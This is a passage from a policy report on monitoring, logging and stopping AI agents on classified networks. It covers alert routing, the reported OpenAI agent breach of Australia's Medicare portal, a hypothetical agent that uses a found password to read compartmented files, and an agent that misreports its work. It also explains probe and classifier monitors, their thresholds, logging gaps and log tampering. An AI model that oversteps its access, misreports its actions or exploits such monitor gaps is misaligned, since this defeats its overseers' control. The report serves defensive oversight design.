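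These splits offer little protection if everyone involved reports to the same commander. A colonel who oversees the users, the operator and the readers can tell all of them to ignore a category of alert. So at least one recipient of the alerts should have a different chain of command. An inspector general's office could receive a weekly copy of the alerts and the decisions on them, without having to respond in real time.

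Users, and the managers responsible for their output, should not be able to switch the monitor off, whether to hide something or, much more commonly, because they find it slow. If the model stops whenever the monitor breaks, a software fault could take a tool away from a headquarters in the middle of an operation, but if the model keeps running, anyone who can crash the monitor can escape it. A reasonable compromise is an emergency override that requires two people from different offices, expires after a few hours and sends a notice outside the command. The same rule should cover changes to filters, particularly under terms like those reported for Google, which must adjust its filters on request and has no veto.

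Claude Gov had part of this arrangement, since Anthropic couldn't read the risk scores. This protected the Pentagon from its vendor, but nobody would have been warned about the model unless someone at the agency or a contractor read the scores.

### Who has the power to stop a model

A stop can apply to one agent's run, one user's account, a tool such as file deletion, or the whole model. The authorizing official has the clearest authority to stop the whole model, because that official accepted the risk of operating the system and can withdraw its authorization. But withdrawal is a formal decision about an entire system, so it is too slow and too broad a way to stop an agent that is deleting files now.

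The orders against Anthropic in early 2026 show how quickly agencies can cut off a model when senior officials want it removed. According to the California court's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude with immediate effect. Department of Homeland Security leaders called for department-wide firewall blocks, and the day after the president's announcement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize Claude. The Pentagon moved far more slowly. On 5 March, its chief information officer gave components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The department didn't announce that it had stopped using them until October.

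The difference probably came from how much the work depended on the model. An office that uses a chatbot for drafting can stop using it the same day, but Claude was built into Maven. The orders show that authority to stop a model is of little use if the work can't continue without it. An agency that wants to be able to stop a model needs a fallback, such as a second model from a different developer, and staff who have practised switching to it. Because these orders came out of a political dispute, they don't show who would act on an alert outside working hours.

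The Pentagon is unlikely to give developers the authority to stop an agent. Hegseth objected to any vendor veto, and the memo that justified excluding Anthropic listed an alleged "approval role in the operational decision chain" as a risk in itself. Those objections don't apply to a government employee with the power to pause an agent. On the hypothetical enclave, the agency could let any duty officer in the security operations centre pause a single run for an hour without approval, and let the authorizing official or a named deputy suspend the whole model. A commander who needed the run to continue could appeal to the deputy but couldn't restart it alone.

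The redacted oversight section of OpenAI's contract may cover stop authority. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also planned a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. The group would be an obvious place to decide who holds that authority, but OpenAI said only that it would discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security.

### How notice of the Medicare breach took 83 days

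A correct alert is of little use until it reaches someone who can act on it. The Medicare case is the best-documented example of an AI incident that took weeks to reach such a person, even though it happened on the open internet, where no classification rules could delay it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the clearest timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the health scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

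OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. It found the incident in a review of billions of past agent runs, begun after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had a record of what the agent did, but either nobody was reading such records as they came in or the monitoring missed this one.

Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told Services Australia. The company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, because a false claim that an agent had hacked a foreign government would have caused trouble too. But the server's owner was better placed than OpenAI to check, and the weakness stayed open in the meantime. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that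 the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

An email reporting a security weakness reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox meant for tips from the public. The agency's security centre works around the clock, but the team checked that inbox once a day, and nobody saw the email until the following afternoon, more than 35 hours later. Staff began checking the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness on the 15th. That day the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's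 AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI had better contacts. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

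| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to notice | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email sent to email seen | 10 to 11 September | Over 35 hours |
| Email sent to prime minister's office informed | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government's part wasn't trivial. Before the breach, the Australian National Audit Office had rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only partly effective.

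OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliament that they could choose whether to tell a victim. In November the government accepted a review's recommendation to make reporting mandatory, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and plans to legislate in 2027. The review called for a time limit, but its length was still unclear. HeadTopics reported that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. That seems sensible, since a company that expects a fine as soon as it reports has a reason to delay by continuing to check the facts.

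### One alert on the hypothetical enclave

Suppose an analyst on the hypothetical enclave asks an agent at 10.40 on a Tuesday evening to compile a report on shipping at a foreign port. The network denies the agent access to a folder. The agent finds a password in an old script, uses it to open the folder and reads 12 files from a compartment the analyst has no right to see. It then writes the report. The monitor gives the run a high score, and an alert appears in the security operations centre.

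To triage the alert, the duty officer compares the analyst's request with the agent's actions. The request doesn't mention the folder or a password, which suggests the agent acted on its own. She still has to rule out a later instruction from the analyst, or text planted in a document to redirect any agent that reads it. She can't open the 12 files because she doesn't have access to their compartment either, so she calls its security officer, who can.

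The centre has authority to declare a security incident, and this one is easy to classify because unauthorized use of a password is a kind of intrusion. The Joint Staff's 2012 manual on handling cyber incidents has categories for intrusions, denial of service and malicious code, but no obvious category for an agent that lies about how many reports it has read. The manual was written long before such agents existed, and there appears to be no public rule on who decides whether a model or its user misbehaved.

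**Containment.** She pauses the run and has the password disabled. The report may contain compartmented material in a place where the analyst and his colleagues can read it, so someone has to lock it and find out whether he has sent it to anyone. She also searches for other runs in which an agent was refused access and then used new credentials. If there are none, pausing one run is probably enough. If she finds six, under six unrelated users, the fault is probably in the model or its set-up, and she should ask for a wider stop.

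The centre can normally disable an account or a password, and the authorizing official can suspend the system. The public rules don't specify who can take the intermediate step of withdrawing an agent's tools from all 20,000 users at 11 p.m. while leaving the model available for plain questions. The contractor is technically able to do it but may want a government instruction first. The agency should name in advance who makes that decision.

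To preserve evidence, the team copies the requests, the agent's actions, the monitor's scores, the settings and the exact version of the model before anyone restarts or repairs anything. Restarting the agent could erase its working memory. The contractor may want to fix the permissions that night, which would help the users but could make the run impossible to reproduce. The team can easily ask the agent why it used the password, and the answer may produce a lead. But the team shouldn't treat the answer as a confession, because it is output from the model under investigation.

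The evidence includes compartmented material, so the compartment's security officer helps decide where the copy goes. The party that runs the monitor shouldn't hold the only copy. Agencies have rules for preserving evidence against a person. Contract terms, which are mostly secret, will determine whether those rules oblige a contractor to keep an old model version that takes up expensive storage and may soon be replaced.

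**Notifying the authorizing official.** By midnight the duty officer tells the authorizing official's deputy that an agent used a password it found, that 12 files are involved, and that she has not yet established the cause. Waiting for certainty would repeat OpenAI's mistake. The message should go to a named person with a phone, and someone should confirm that the person has read it.

The deputy can let the system run, limit it or suspend it. That choice belongs to the authorizing official because the alert may undermine the basis of the original authorization, for example if it assumed that agents would stop when the network blocked them. The insider-threat office should also hear about the alert before anyone questions the analyst, in case he did direct the agent. No public rule appears to set a score or type of behaviour that would require reporting a model to this level, or a deadline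 for doing so, so a busy centre could close the case as a leaked password.

**Deciding whether to tell the developer.** The developer could say whether it has seen this behaviour before, warn its other customers and train against it, all without seeing the 12 files. The team could write a short description of the pattern and reproduce it on an unclassified system with invented documents. If the developer has cleared staff on the network, they could look at the original run, provided the agency grants them access to the compartment.

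The official responsible for the classified information decides what can be released, and the contracting officer has the formal channel to the company. Australia's planned law would make developers tell governments about incidents, but no public American document requires either of these officials, or their agency, to tell a developer. An agency in a dispute with its supplier, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic, might well keep quiet, and other agencies would then receive the next version of the model with the fault still in it.

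## Choosing what to log and protecting the record

In the shipping example, the duty officer could tell the analyst's request from the agent's actions because the log recorded them separately, which many logs don't do. A network's ordinary records might show only that an account connected to the model at 10.40 p.m. and that someone opened 12 files a few minutes later. The agency has to decide what to log before the model goes live, because nobody can recover a prompt that the system didn't save.

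### The fields of a usable record

| Field | What an investigator can work out from it |
|---|---|
| User and role | Whose account made the request, and what access that person had at the time |
| Time | The order of events, and which login or file records to compare |
| Model and monitor version | Whether a fault began with an update, and which version to use in a reconstruction |
| System prompt | Whether the application's own instructions caused the behaviour |
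| Input | What the user asked for, and whether the request broke a rule |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the model drew on files outside the user's need-to-know, or on planted text |
| Reasoning text, where available | Leads on why the model took a step |
| Output | What the user learned and might have passed on |
| Tool calls and results | What an agent did, for comparison with what it reported |
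| Risk score | Whether the monitor caught the problem, and how close the score came to the threshold |
| Human decision | Who saw an alert, when, and what they did about it |

The system prompt contains the instructions that the application sends to the model before the user's request. A contractor can rewrite it without changing the model, so an investigator whose logs record only the model version may misidentify the cause of a problem.

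Reasoning text is the intermediate working that some models write before they answer. If the agent wrote that it had found a password and would try it, the investigator has a good lead. But the reasoning text may not reflect what produced the behaviour, and the same is true of an agent's answers to questions afterwards. Some developers also supply only a summary of the reasoning text.

A risk score means little without the other fields. With only the scores from Claude Gov's safeguard, for example, someone could tell that one prompt scored higher than another but not much else. Recording the human decision also lets an auditor check the reviewers and notice, for instance, one who closes every alert within four seconds.

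The log should include failures. In the shipping example, the first sign of trouble was a refused request for a folder, which a log of only successful actions would have left out.

### Linking the records of an agent's run

A person who types one question produces one record, but the agent that compiled the shipping report might have called the model 30 times and used tools 15 times, on a search service, a file server and a document editor that each keep their own logs. Because the agent logged in to the file server with a password it found, the server's log would list the 12 files under that password's account. An investigator who searched that log for the analyst's name would find only one refused request.

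The application can prevent this by giving the run an identifier at the start and attaching it to every record of the run. Each record also needs its own number and the number of the step that caused it. An investigator can then work back from an opened file to the tool call, to the model output that requested the call, and to the analyst's instruction. If one agent starts others, the investigator can use the same numbers to see which agent started which.

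The application should write these records, not the agent. An agent that falsely reports reading 60 intelligence reports could also falsely log reading them. The tools' own logs provide a second record to check against.

Run identifiers are least reliable when an agent leaves its expected route. If it connects directly to the file server with a password it found, the server receives no run identifier, and the investigator has to match records by time and network address. That works only if the machines' clocks agree. On a busy server, a two-minute clock error could lead the investigator to attribute the file access to someone else's run.

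### The rules for national security systems

No public rule sets out these fields for an AI model on a classified network. Officials had people and ordinary software in mind when they wrote the rules that do apply.

The audit controls in SP 800-53, which have the prefix AU, cover which events a system logs, what each record contains, who reviews the records and how long the agency keeps them. Under AU-3, a record must establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. An entry showing that an analyst called a model at 10.40 p.m. and received an answer could satisfy AU-3 without including any of the prompt.

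For national security systems, an interagency committee (CNSS) sets the minimum selection of these controls in an instruction, CNSSI 1253. The July 2022 edition, CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), replaced one from 2014. It builds on Revision 5 of SP 800-53 and takes precedence where the two differ. It requires staff to review audit records at least weekly, which on the hypothetical enclave means a million requests per review. The list of events to log is in a separate document, CNSSI 1015.

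CNSSI 1253 also adds "session audit", the ability to record the content of a user's session, as a defence against insiders. An agency therefore needs to be able to capture prompts, though not necessarily to capture every one. If logging fails, the system must raise an alert in near real time. None of the baselines (the minimum sets of controls) requires the system to shut down, so a model could keep answering unlogged unless the agency adds that requirement.

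Intelligence agencies have a further standard, ICS 500-27, *Collection and Sharing of Audit Data*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2011 and released in 2016 under the Freedom of Information Act. It lists events such as logins, file access, printing, exports and permission changes, and requires records of both successes and failures for most of them. Systems must also be able to capture keystrokes, screens and "full application content", including chat. That phrase is broad enough to cover a conversation with a language model, and a clause on "processes acting on behalf of a user" fits an AI agent well.

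The standard is dated, though, and its examples of applications are Netscape, IE and Lotus Notes. A change to a system prompt might count as a configuration change, but no event on the list resembles a monitor's score or one agent starting another.

CNSSD 504, a directive on insider threats, fits agents less well. It defines user activity monitoring (UAM) as the ability to record the actions of "an individual, at any time, on any device" that accesses government information. *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, a bulletin from the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), lists the minimum capabilities: keystroke monitoring, capture of full application content, screen capture, tracking of documents after their names or locations change, and attribution of all this data to a specific user. On the analyst's workstation, these tools would capture the request and the finished report. They could miss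 everything the agent did in between, because it worked on a server with no keyboard or screen. The bulletin describes the 2014 directive. A 2016 version adds controls on privileged users, such as system administrators, but NITTF lists it as not publicly available.

The best-known federal logging rule of recent years, memorandum M-21-31, never applied to these networks. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in 2021 and excluded national security systems in a footnote. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), numbered M-26-14, rescinded and replaced it on 22 May. The new memorandum also excludes national security systems, along with certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It mentions AI as something attackers use and as a way to analyse logs, but it does not require agencies to log a model's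 prompts or actions.

An authorizing official could still borrow from the civilian rules. In August 2026 CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, published a Logging Reference Architecture to accompany M-26-14. CISA encourages other government organisations to use it as a benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. But an agency would have to write its own requirement for the AI-specific fields, such as the system prompt and the monitor version, and put it in the contract.

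### What a cloud provider's log captures

Cloud providers already sell some of the logging tools. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock, which can log each call to a model. Logging is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*.

Once a customer turns on logging, Bedrock records the time, the account, the region, the model, the identity that made the call, and the full request and response. The request should include the system prompt and any retrieved documents, since the model receives both as part of the request. Tool results should also appear, but only what the application passes back to the model, so an investigator would still need the tool's own records to learn what the tool did.

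The identity field may also fail to show which analyst made a request. It identifies the caller to Bedrock, which on a shared platform could be an application that uses one account for everybody. The application can add tags that name the analyst, but they are optional, and Bedrock doesn't generate them. The documented record has no field for a reviewer's decision or a separate monitor's score, so the agency would have to link those to the record through the request's identifier.

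The log covers calls made through one set of connection points, or endpoints. AWS notes that it does not currently include calls through others, such as bedrock-mantle. A contractor who moved an application to that endpoint for an unrelated reason could stop prompts from being logged without changing the log settings. An administrator with the right permissions can also delete the logging configuration. Both changes should trigger an alert to someone outside the contractor's team.

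This documentation describes AWS's general service and doesn't establish whether the feature exists in the company's Secret and Top Secret regions. Bhatnagar calls the logging a best practice in *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation*, but AWS notes on the guide that capabilities might vary by region. A buyer needs its host, whether AWS, Microsoft or Google, to state in writing whether the feature is available in the region it will use. A sensible first test would be to send a known request through each application and look for it in the log.

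### How long to keep the record

CNSSI 1253 leaves the retention period to the National Archives' general schedules, which set different periods depending on how an agency categorises the log. One of these, *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023), covers security records. Agencies may apply it to national security systems or submit their own schedule. Washington Headquarters Services' *OSW Records Disposition Schedules* (2026) applies several categories from Schedule 3.2, including those for audit trails, to Pentagon headquarters offices.

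| Type of record | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trails, ordinary systems | Until business use ceases | National Archives; Washington Headquarters Services |
| Audit trails, highly sensitive systems | Six years after a password change or the closing of the account | National Archives; Washington Headquarters Services |
| Cybersecurity event logs | 30 months, or longer for business use | National Archives |
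| Files on a security incident | Three years after follow-up ends, or longer for business use | National Archives |
| Civilian agencies' security logs | At least 12 months, the first six of them searchable | OMB; doesn't bind national security systems |
| Prompts and answers, as content | No general period; depends on their use | National Archives |

Under National Archives guidance, each agency decides which of its systems are sensitive enough for the six-year period. A model that reads Secret intelligence seems an obvious candidate. The 30-month period rests on M-21-31, a memorandum OMB has since rescinded. There may be another minimum that isn't public. DTEX, a vendor of monitoring software, mentions a five-year retention requirement when describing how its product satisfies CNSSD 504, but outsiders can't check that against the current directive.

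Prompts are hard to classify because the general schedule doesn't apply to "system data or content", and a prompt in an audit log is both content and evidence of how someone used the system. The National Archives addressed AI directly in August 2026 in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which covers inputs, outputs and audit trails. Using AI doesn't in itself create a federal record, and whether a prompt or answer becomes one depends on the circumstances, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). FedScoop reported that use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules. Query results that the agency never acts on are not records, according to a summary by the software vendor Qflow, *NARA says AI use doesn’t automatically create federal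 records*.

That test makes sense for preserving the history of government decisions, but it is a poor guide to what an investigator needs. If the analyst never used anything from the 12 compartmented files, the files would not have affected any decision, yet the agent's reading of them is the whole incident. An August 2025 Army memo goes further than that test. It requires system owners to capture and manage records generated through AI systems, and specifically mentions prompts and AI-generated content (U.S. Army, 2025; copy hosted on a third-party site).

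An agency should therefore decide how long to keep its security log based on how long problems take to surface. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach, and it found the breach only because it had kept records of past runs. Espionage cases can take years to surface. Six years seems reasonable for the hypothetical enclave's basic record.

The storage needed is modest. If an average request and its answer, with the other fields, come to 12 KB, then 200,000 requests a day produce 2.4 GB, or 600 GB over a year of 250 working days. Keeping copies of the retrieved documents might raise the average to 200 KB, which gives 40 GB a day and 10 TB a year. Six years of logs would take 3.6 TB without the documents and 60 TB with them. A few large hard disks could hold 60 TB, not counting backup copies.

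Agents increase the volume of log data. If each request sets off 20 calls to the model and each call carries 200 KB, the enclave produces 800 GB a day and 200 TB a year. Much of that is repeated text, because an agent typically sends the same documents back to the model at every step. The system can store each version of a document once and put a reference in the log. It then has to keep old versions for as long as the log, or an investigator who follows a reference to a file that someone has since edited will find the wrong text.

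Size also affects where the record is stored. Bedrock puts requests and responses of up to 100 KB inside the log entry and stores anything larger as a separate object. The record of a request with 200 KB of documents would therefore be in two places, and the agency would have to protect both.

OMB's experience suggests that cheap storage is a poor reason to keep everything. One reason it gave for the change in M-26-14 was that retaining vast quantities of log data "without clear utility" had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Disk space is probably the smallest cost of an AI log on a classified network. The agency also needs cleared people to run the log store, software to search it, and protection for a collection that foreign intelligence services would very much want.

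### Why the log is sensitive

A prompt carries the classification of whatever the user puts in it. If an analyst pastes in a Secret paragraph, the log entry is Secret, and ICS 500-27 requires agencies to mark and handle audit data at the appropriate level. The system's answer can be more sensitive than the prompt. MeriTalk reported a plausible hypothetical from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, which sells security software. In it, an AI system has maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness figures and deployment information. If a user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system could produce an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained.

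The same thing happens in the log without anyone asking a question. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items don't reveal. Classified items can also be more sensitive together than any one of them is alone. A spy would learn very little from one request about a foreign port, but 300 in a week, from analysts who normally cover amphibious landings, would suggest an operation. The application can label each entry from its source documents, but it can't easily detect when the collection has become more sensitive than any entry. Labelling the whole store at the network's highest level is a simple solution, but it makes later release to a lower domain harder.

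Full capture is more dangerous on a network with compartments. The enclave keeps the submarine analysts from reading about human sources, but a single log store would hold both groups' prompts, and its administrator could read more than any of the analysts. One remedy is to split each record. The central store receives the user, time, versions, identifiers and score, while the prompt, documents and answer stay inside the compartment, encrypted with a key that only the compartment's staff hold. The duty officer could then see that an agent had opened 12 compartmented files and call the security officer without reading the files. Splitting records slows investigations, and for the most closely held programmes, even the central entry may reveal too much.

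Privacy is also a reason not to log everything. The privacy baseline in CNSSI 1253 includes a control that limits personal information in audit records. The enclave's log would in effect be an index of everyone the analysts had asked about, including some Americans. Removing the names would reduce the privacy risk, but it would also hide an analyst's search for a former spouse. Keeping the names and restricting who can search for them seems the better compromise.

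Prompts from lawyers and inspectors general are harder to handle. An agency lawyer may use the model to prepare confidential advice, which courts generally protect from disclosure in a lawsuit. If contractors can browse the prompts, an opponent could argue that the agency failed to keep the advice confidential. An inspector general who uses the model while investigating the agency's director would expose the investigation to anyone with access to the log. Each office could have its own content store, with access only through someone who has no part in the matter.

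A whistleblower has no separate office to protect them. An analyst might ask the model whether a surveillance programme is legal, then use the model to draft a complaint to the inspector general. A supervisor who can search the log could identify the analyst before the complaint arrives. The law forbids retaliation for such a complaint, but the analyst would have to prove the retaliation afterwards. The agency can't exempt these prompts from logging, because anyone with something to hide could then avoid logging by starting a request with "draft a complaint".

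ICS 500-27 requires agencies to restrict audit data to staff who need it for their duties, monitor what those staff do with it, and consult lawyers and privacy officials on keystroke and content capture. Agencies must also log each time someone opens the audit data. However, the standard doesn't mention whistleblowers or legal privilege. An agency could fill part of the gap by denying users' supervisors access to the log, requiring a written reason for each search for a named employee, and sending a list of those searches to the inspector general.

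With those limits in place, full capture is probably the right choice for an enclave where agents can open files and run tools. Nobody can tell in advance which of 200,000 daily requests will matter, and a 1% sample would very likely have missed the shipping run. The case for full capture is weaker for a drafting tool with no access to files. The agency could also delete most prompt text after a year or so, where records law allows, and keep the central entries for six years.

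### Hash chains and write-once storage

The people best able to alter a log are often the ones who run it. A contractor whose script contained a password might want to remove the evidence. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing a single character of the data gives a completely different one. In a chain, the software calculates each record's fingerprint from the record and the previous fingerprint together:

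F1 = hash(record 1)
F2 = hash(F1 + record 2)
F3 = hash(F2 + record 3)

Here are three records from the shipping run with invented four-character fingerprints. Real ones are much longer, commonly 64 characters.

| Record | Event | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.41 p.m.: file server refuses the agent access to a folder | None | 4F2A |
| 2 | 10.43 p.m.: agent logs in with a password from an old script | 4F2A | B871 |
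| 3 | 10.44 p.m.: agent opens 12 files | B871 | 0D95 |

Suppose the contractor edits record 2 so that the agent appears to have used its own credentials. An auditor who recalculates the record's fingerprint gets 62E0 instead of B871. If the contractor replaces the stored B871 with 62E0, record 2 passes the check but record 3 fails, because its fingerprint, 0D95, was calculated from B871. Deleting record 2 also makes record 3 fail.

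The contractor could then recalculate every later fingerprint, which takes a computer moments, and the chain would be consistent again. The agency therefore has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the contractor can't reach. If the inspector general's office received 0D95 at 11 p.m. and record 3 later has a different fingerprint, someone has changed the log. The copy also reveals the removal of record 3, which would otherwise leave a valid chain of two records. If the agency sends a copy every hour, the contractor can change only the records made since the last copy without being detected.

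The chain can't restore altered text or identify who altered it. Even when intact, it doesn't prove that the records were true when the software wrote them, and it can't reveal events that were never logged. If the agent's login with the stolen password had produced no record, the remaining fingerprints would still match. Finding such a gap takes a separate completeness test.

The minimum rules for protecting audit records from tampering are fairly weak. CNSSI 1253 rates systems low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and it requires cryptographic protection of audit records only where integrity is high. A Top Secret system with a moderate integrity rating could meet the baseline without it. For systems with a high rating, the instruction calls for storing audit records on a physically separate system at least weekly, which leaves up to a week in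 which someone could tamper with them. Civilian agencies, by contrast, must regularly hash their logs to reach the third of the four maturity levels in M-26-14, and OMB expects them to reach that level within 320 days of CISA's architecture.

Write-once storage lets the system add records but prevents it from changing or erasing them, either indefinitely or until a set date. CNSSI 1253 lists this kind of hardware as an option but doesn't include it in any of its baselines. It is worth having because a hash chain can reveal tampering but can't restore the log if an intruder destroys the only copy.

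Write-once logs cause trouble when secrets end up in the wrong place, which officials call spillage. ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018) cites a 2008 national instruction on the subject. If a user pastes Top Secret text into a model on a Secret network, the text also goes into the log. Staff could delete the entry from an ordinary log, but they might have to destroy an entire write-once disk, along with everyone else's records on it.

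The split record can avoid this problem by keeping the text of prompts and answers in storage that staff can erase, while the write-once store holds the central entries, each with a fingerprint of its prompt and answer. Two people from different offices could approve deleting the spilled text, and the system would log their decision. The chain would still verify because it includes only the fingerprint of the text. An investigator would know that a prompt had existed, who sent it and who removed it, but would have to rely on the two officials' account of what it contained.

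## Running a monitoring model inside the network

Even with a log that nobody can alter, reviewers can't catch problems the same day unless they know which of its 200,000 new entries to read. The monitoring model picks out those entries, and in an enclave it has to run on whatever hardware the network has.

### From request to alert

The simplest place for a monitor is the gateway, the server that passes requests from applications to the model. There it can read every application's requests and the model's answers. It misses what an agent does with its tools unless the tool calls also go through the gateway. A monitor can also run on the model's server and read the model's internal calculations, but only that server's operator can install it. Running the monitor on the log minutes or hours later requires no change to the live system, but it can't stop a harmful action before it happens.

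A single monitor that reads every prompt would expose compartmented work to the monitor's maintainers, as a single log store would. The agency could instead run a copy in each compartment and let only the scores leave the compartment. That takes more memory, and each copy has fewer examples of normal work to learn from.

The monitor's accuracy also depends on how much it reads, because some answers look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced separate checks on requests and answers with a classifier that reads the two together. Testers who tried to get past the new classifier found serious failures less than half as often per attempt. For an agent, the monitor needs to read the whole run. In the shipping example, the analyst's request and the finished report both looked ordinary, and only the steps in between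 showed the problem.

The monitor then turns what it has read into a score. One cheap method is a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each number by a weight that it learned in training and adds up the results:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The function σ converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1, so a sum of −4 gives 0.02 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the sums over 16 tokens so that one alarming word doesn't give a harmless passage a high score. A language-model monitor instead receives the text with written instructions and replies with yes, no or a number.

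The operator sets a threshold, the score at which something happens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold that gave the smallest weighted average of several error rates:

weighted error = (c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + …) / (c₁ + c₂ + …)

Each e is the error rate on one type of request, and each c is the weight given to that error. The Google DeepMind team gave a weight of 50 to flagging an ordinary request, 5 to missing an attack and 2 to flagging a harmless question about computer security. Those weights suit a public service where almost all users are harmless. An enclave whose monitor only alerts a reviewer could reasonably give more weight to missed attacks.

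The hypothetical enclave could record every score, alert the duty officer when a score exceeds 0.8, and pause an agent when its score exceeds 0.95. Claude Gov's safeguard records every score but does not send alerts or pause agents.

### Blocking an answer or reviewing it later

A blocking monitor must finish its check before the user gets the answer or the agent takes its next step, so the check adds to the user's wait. If a language-model monitor took four seconds to check each of the shipping agent's 15 tool calls, the run would take a minute longer. An analyst waiting for a report could accept that, but a four-second delay on every answer would be very irritating to someone asking a series of short questions.

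OpenAI uses both approaches, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In higher-risk uses, classifiers read the model's activations. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system holds back the text until a second check decides whether to release it, so only suspicious answers are delayed. OpenAI runs a different monitor alongside agents to catch any that exceed their instructions. This monitor can pause or end a conversation, but the company acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. In the shipping example, the agent logged in with the password at 10.43 p.m. and opened the files at 10.44, so a monitor that needed two minutes would have been too late.

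Reviewing afterwards also takes less hardware. A blocking monitor needs enough computing capacity for the busiest hours, and an isolated network can't rent extra servers to provide it. A monitor that reviews the log can catch up overnight, but an alert about misuse on Tuesday morning then arrives on Wednesday.

The strongest reason to be cautious about blocking is that wrong blocks can do harm. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the enclave's monitor would stop 200 legitimate requests a day. Most of those users would lose a minute rewording a question, but an officer who needs to know how a radar behaves while an aircraft is within its range can't wait for an appeal. Users who are wrongly blocked several times may also switch to an unmonitored tool.

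Anthropic's commercial safeguards pair classifiers that block in real time with more powerful ones that look for problems offline, and the company already exempts some users' model output from the blocking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, goes further and suggests that access controls without detailed monitoring might be more appropriate where users handle classified information. That is a sensible limit on what a developer sees, but a less convincing argument against a monitor that the agency runs itself, because the agency already records its users' activity and vetting users doesn't show what an agent will do with a password it finds.

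The hypothetical enclave would probably do best to let answers through and review the suspicious ones within minutes, but to hold a few kinds of agent action until a check is complete. These would include deleting files, logging in with credentials that nobody issued to the agent, and sending data out of the enclave. Such actions should be rare enough that the delay does little harm, and the duty officer should be able to release one quickly. In some of its products, OpenAI lets users decide whether a paused agent should resume. That wouldn't work on the enclave, because the user may be misusing the system.

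### Small classifiers and language-model monitors

A probe takes little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs roughly 8 billion. Using a monitor about as capable as the main model could double the computation needed for every request. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use has a "significant compute cost".

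The table combines the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of the methods with what each would need on an isolated network.

| Method | What the network needs | Cost and delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Access to the model's activations, and usually a new probe for each model version | Almost none | Unfamiliar kinds of material |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples and a separate small model | Moderate; can check an answer as the model writes it | Takes time to retrain when the rules change |
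| Instructed language model | Written instructions and spare computing capacity | Highest of the automated methods | Cost; a smaller model saves money but may be less accurate |
| Human review | Reviewers with clearance and need-to-know | Minutes per case | Can't keep up with volume |

The methods differ more in cost than in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues tested monitors for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. Their preferred probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given written instructions, each missed 8.6% of short harmful requests, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. In conversations that became harmful over several turns, Flash missed 14% and the probe missed 26%.

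Long inputs were harder to monitor. A basic probe trained on short requests missed 99% of the harmful requests that came with very large amounts of code. Newer designs missed a few per cent. Analysts often paste in whole reports, so an agency should ask a supplier what length of text its monitor was built for.

The best results came from using the probe for the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Flash. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide.

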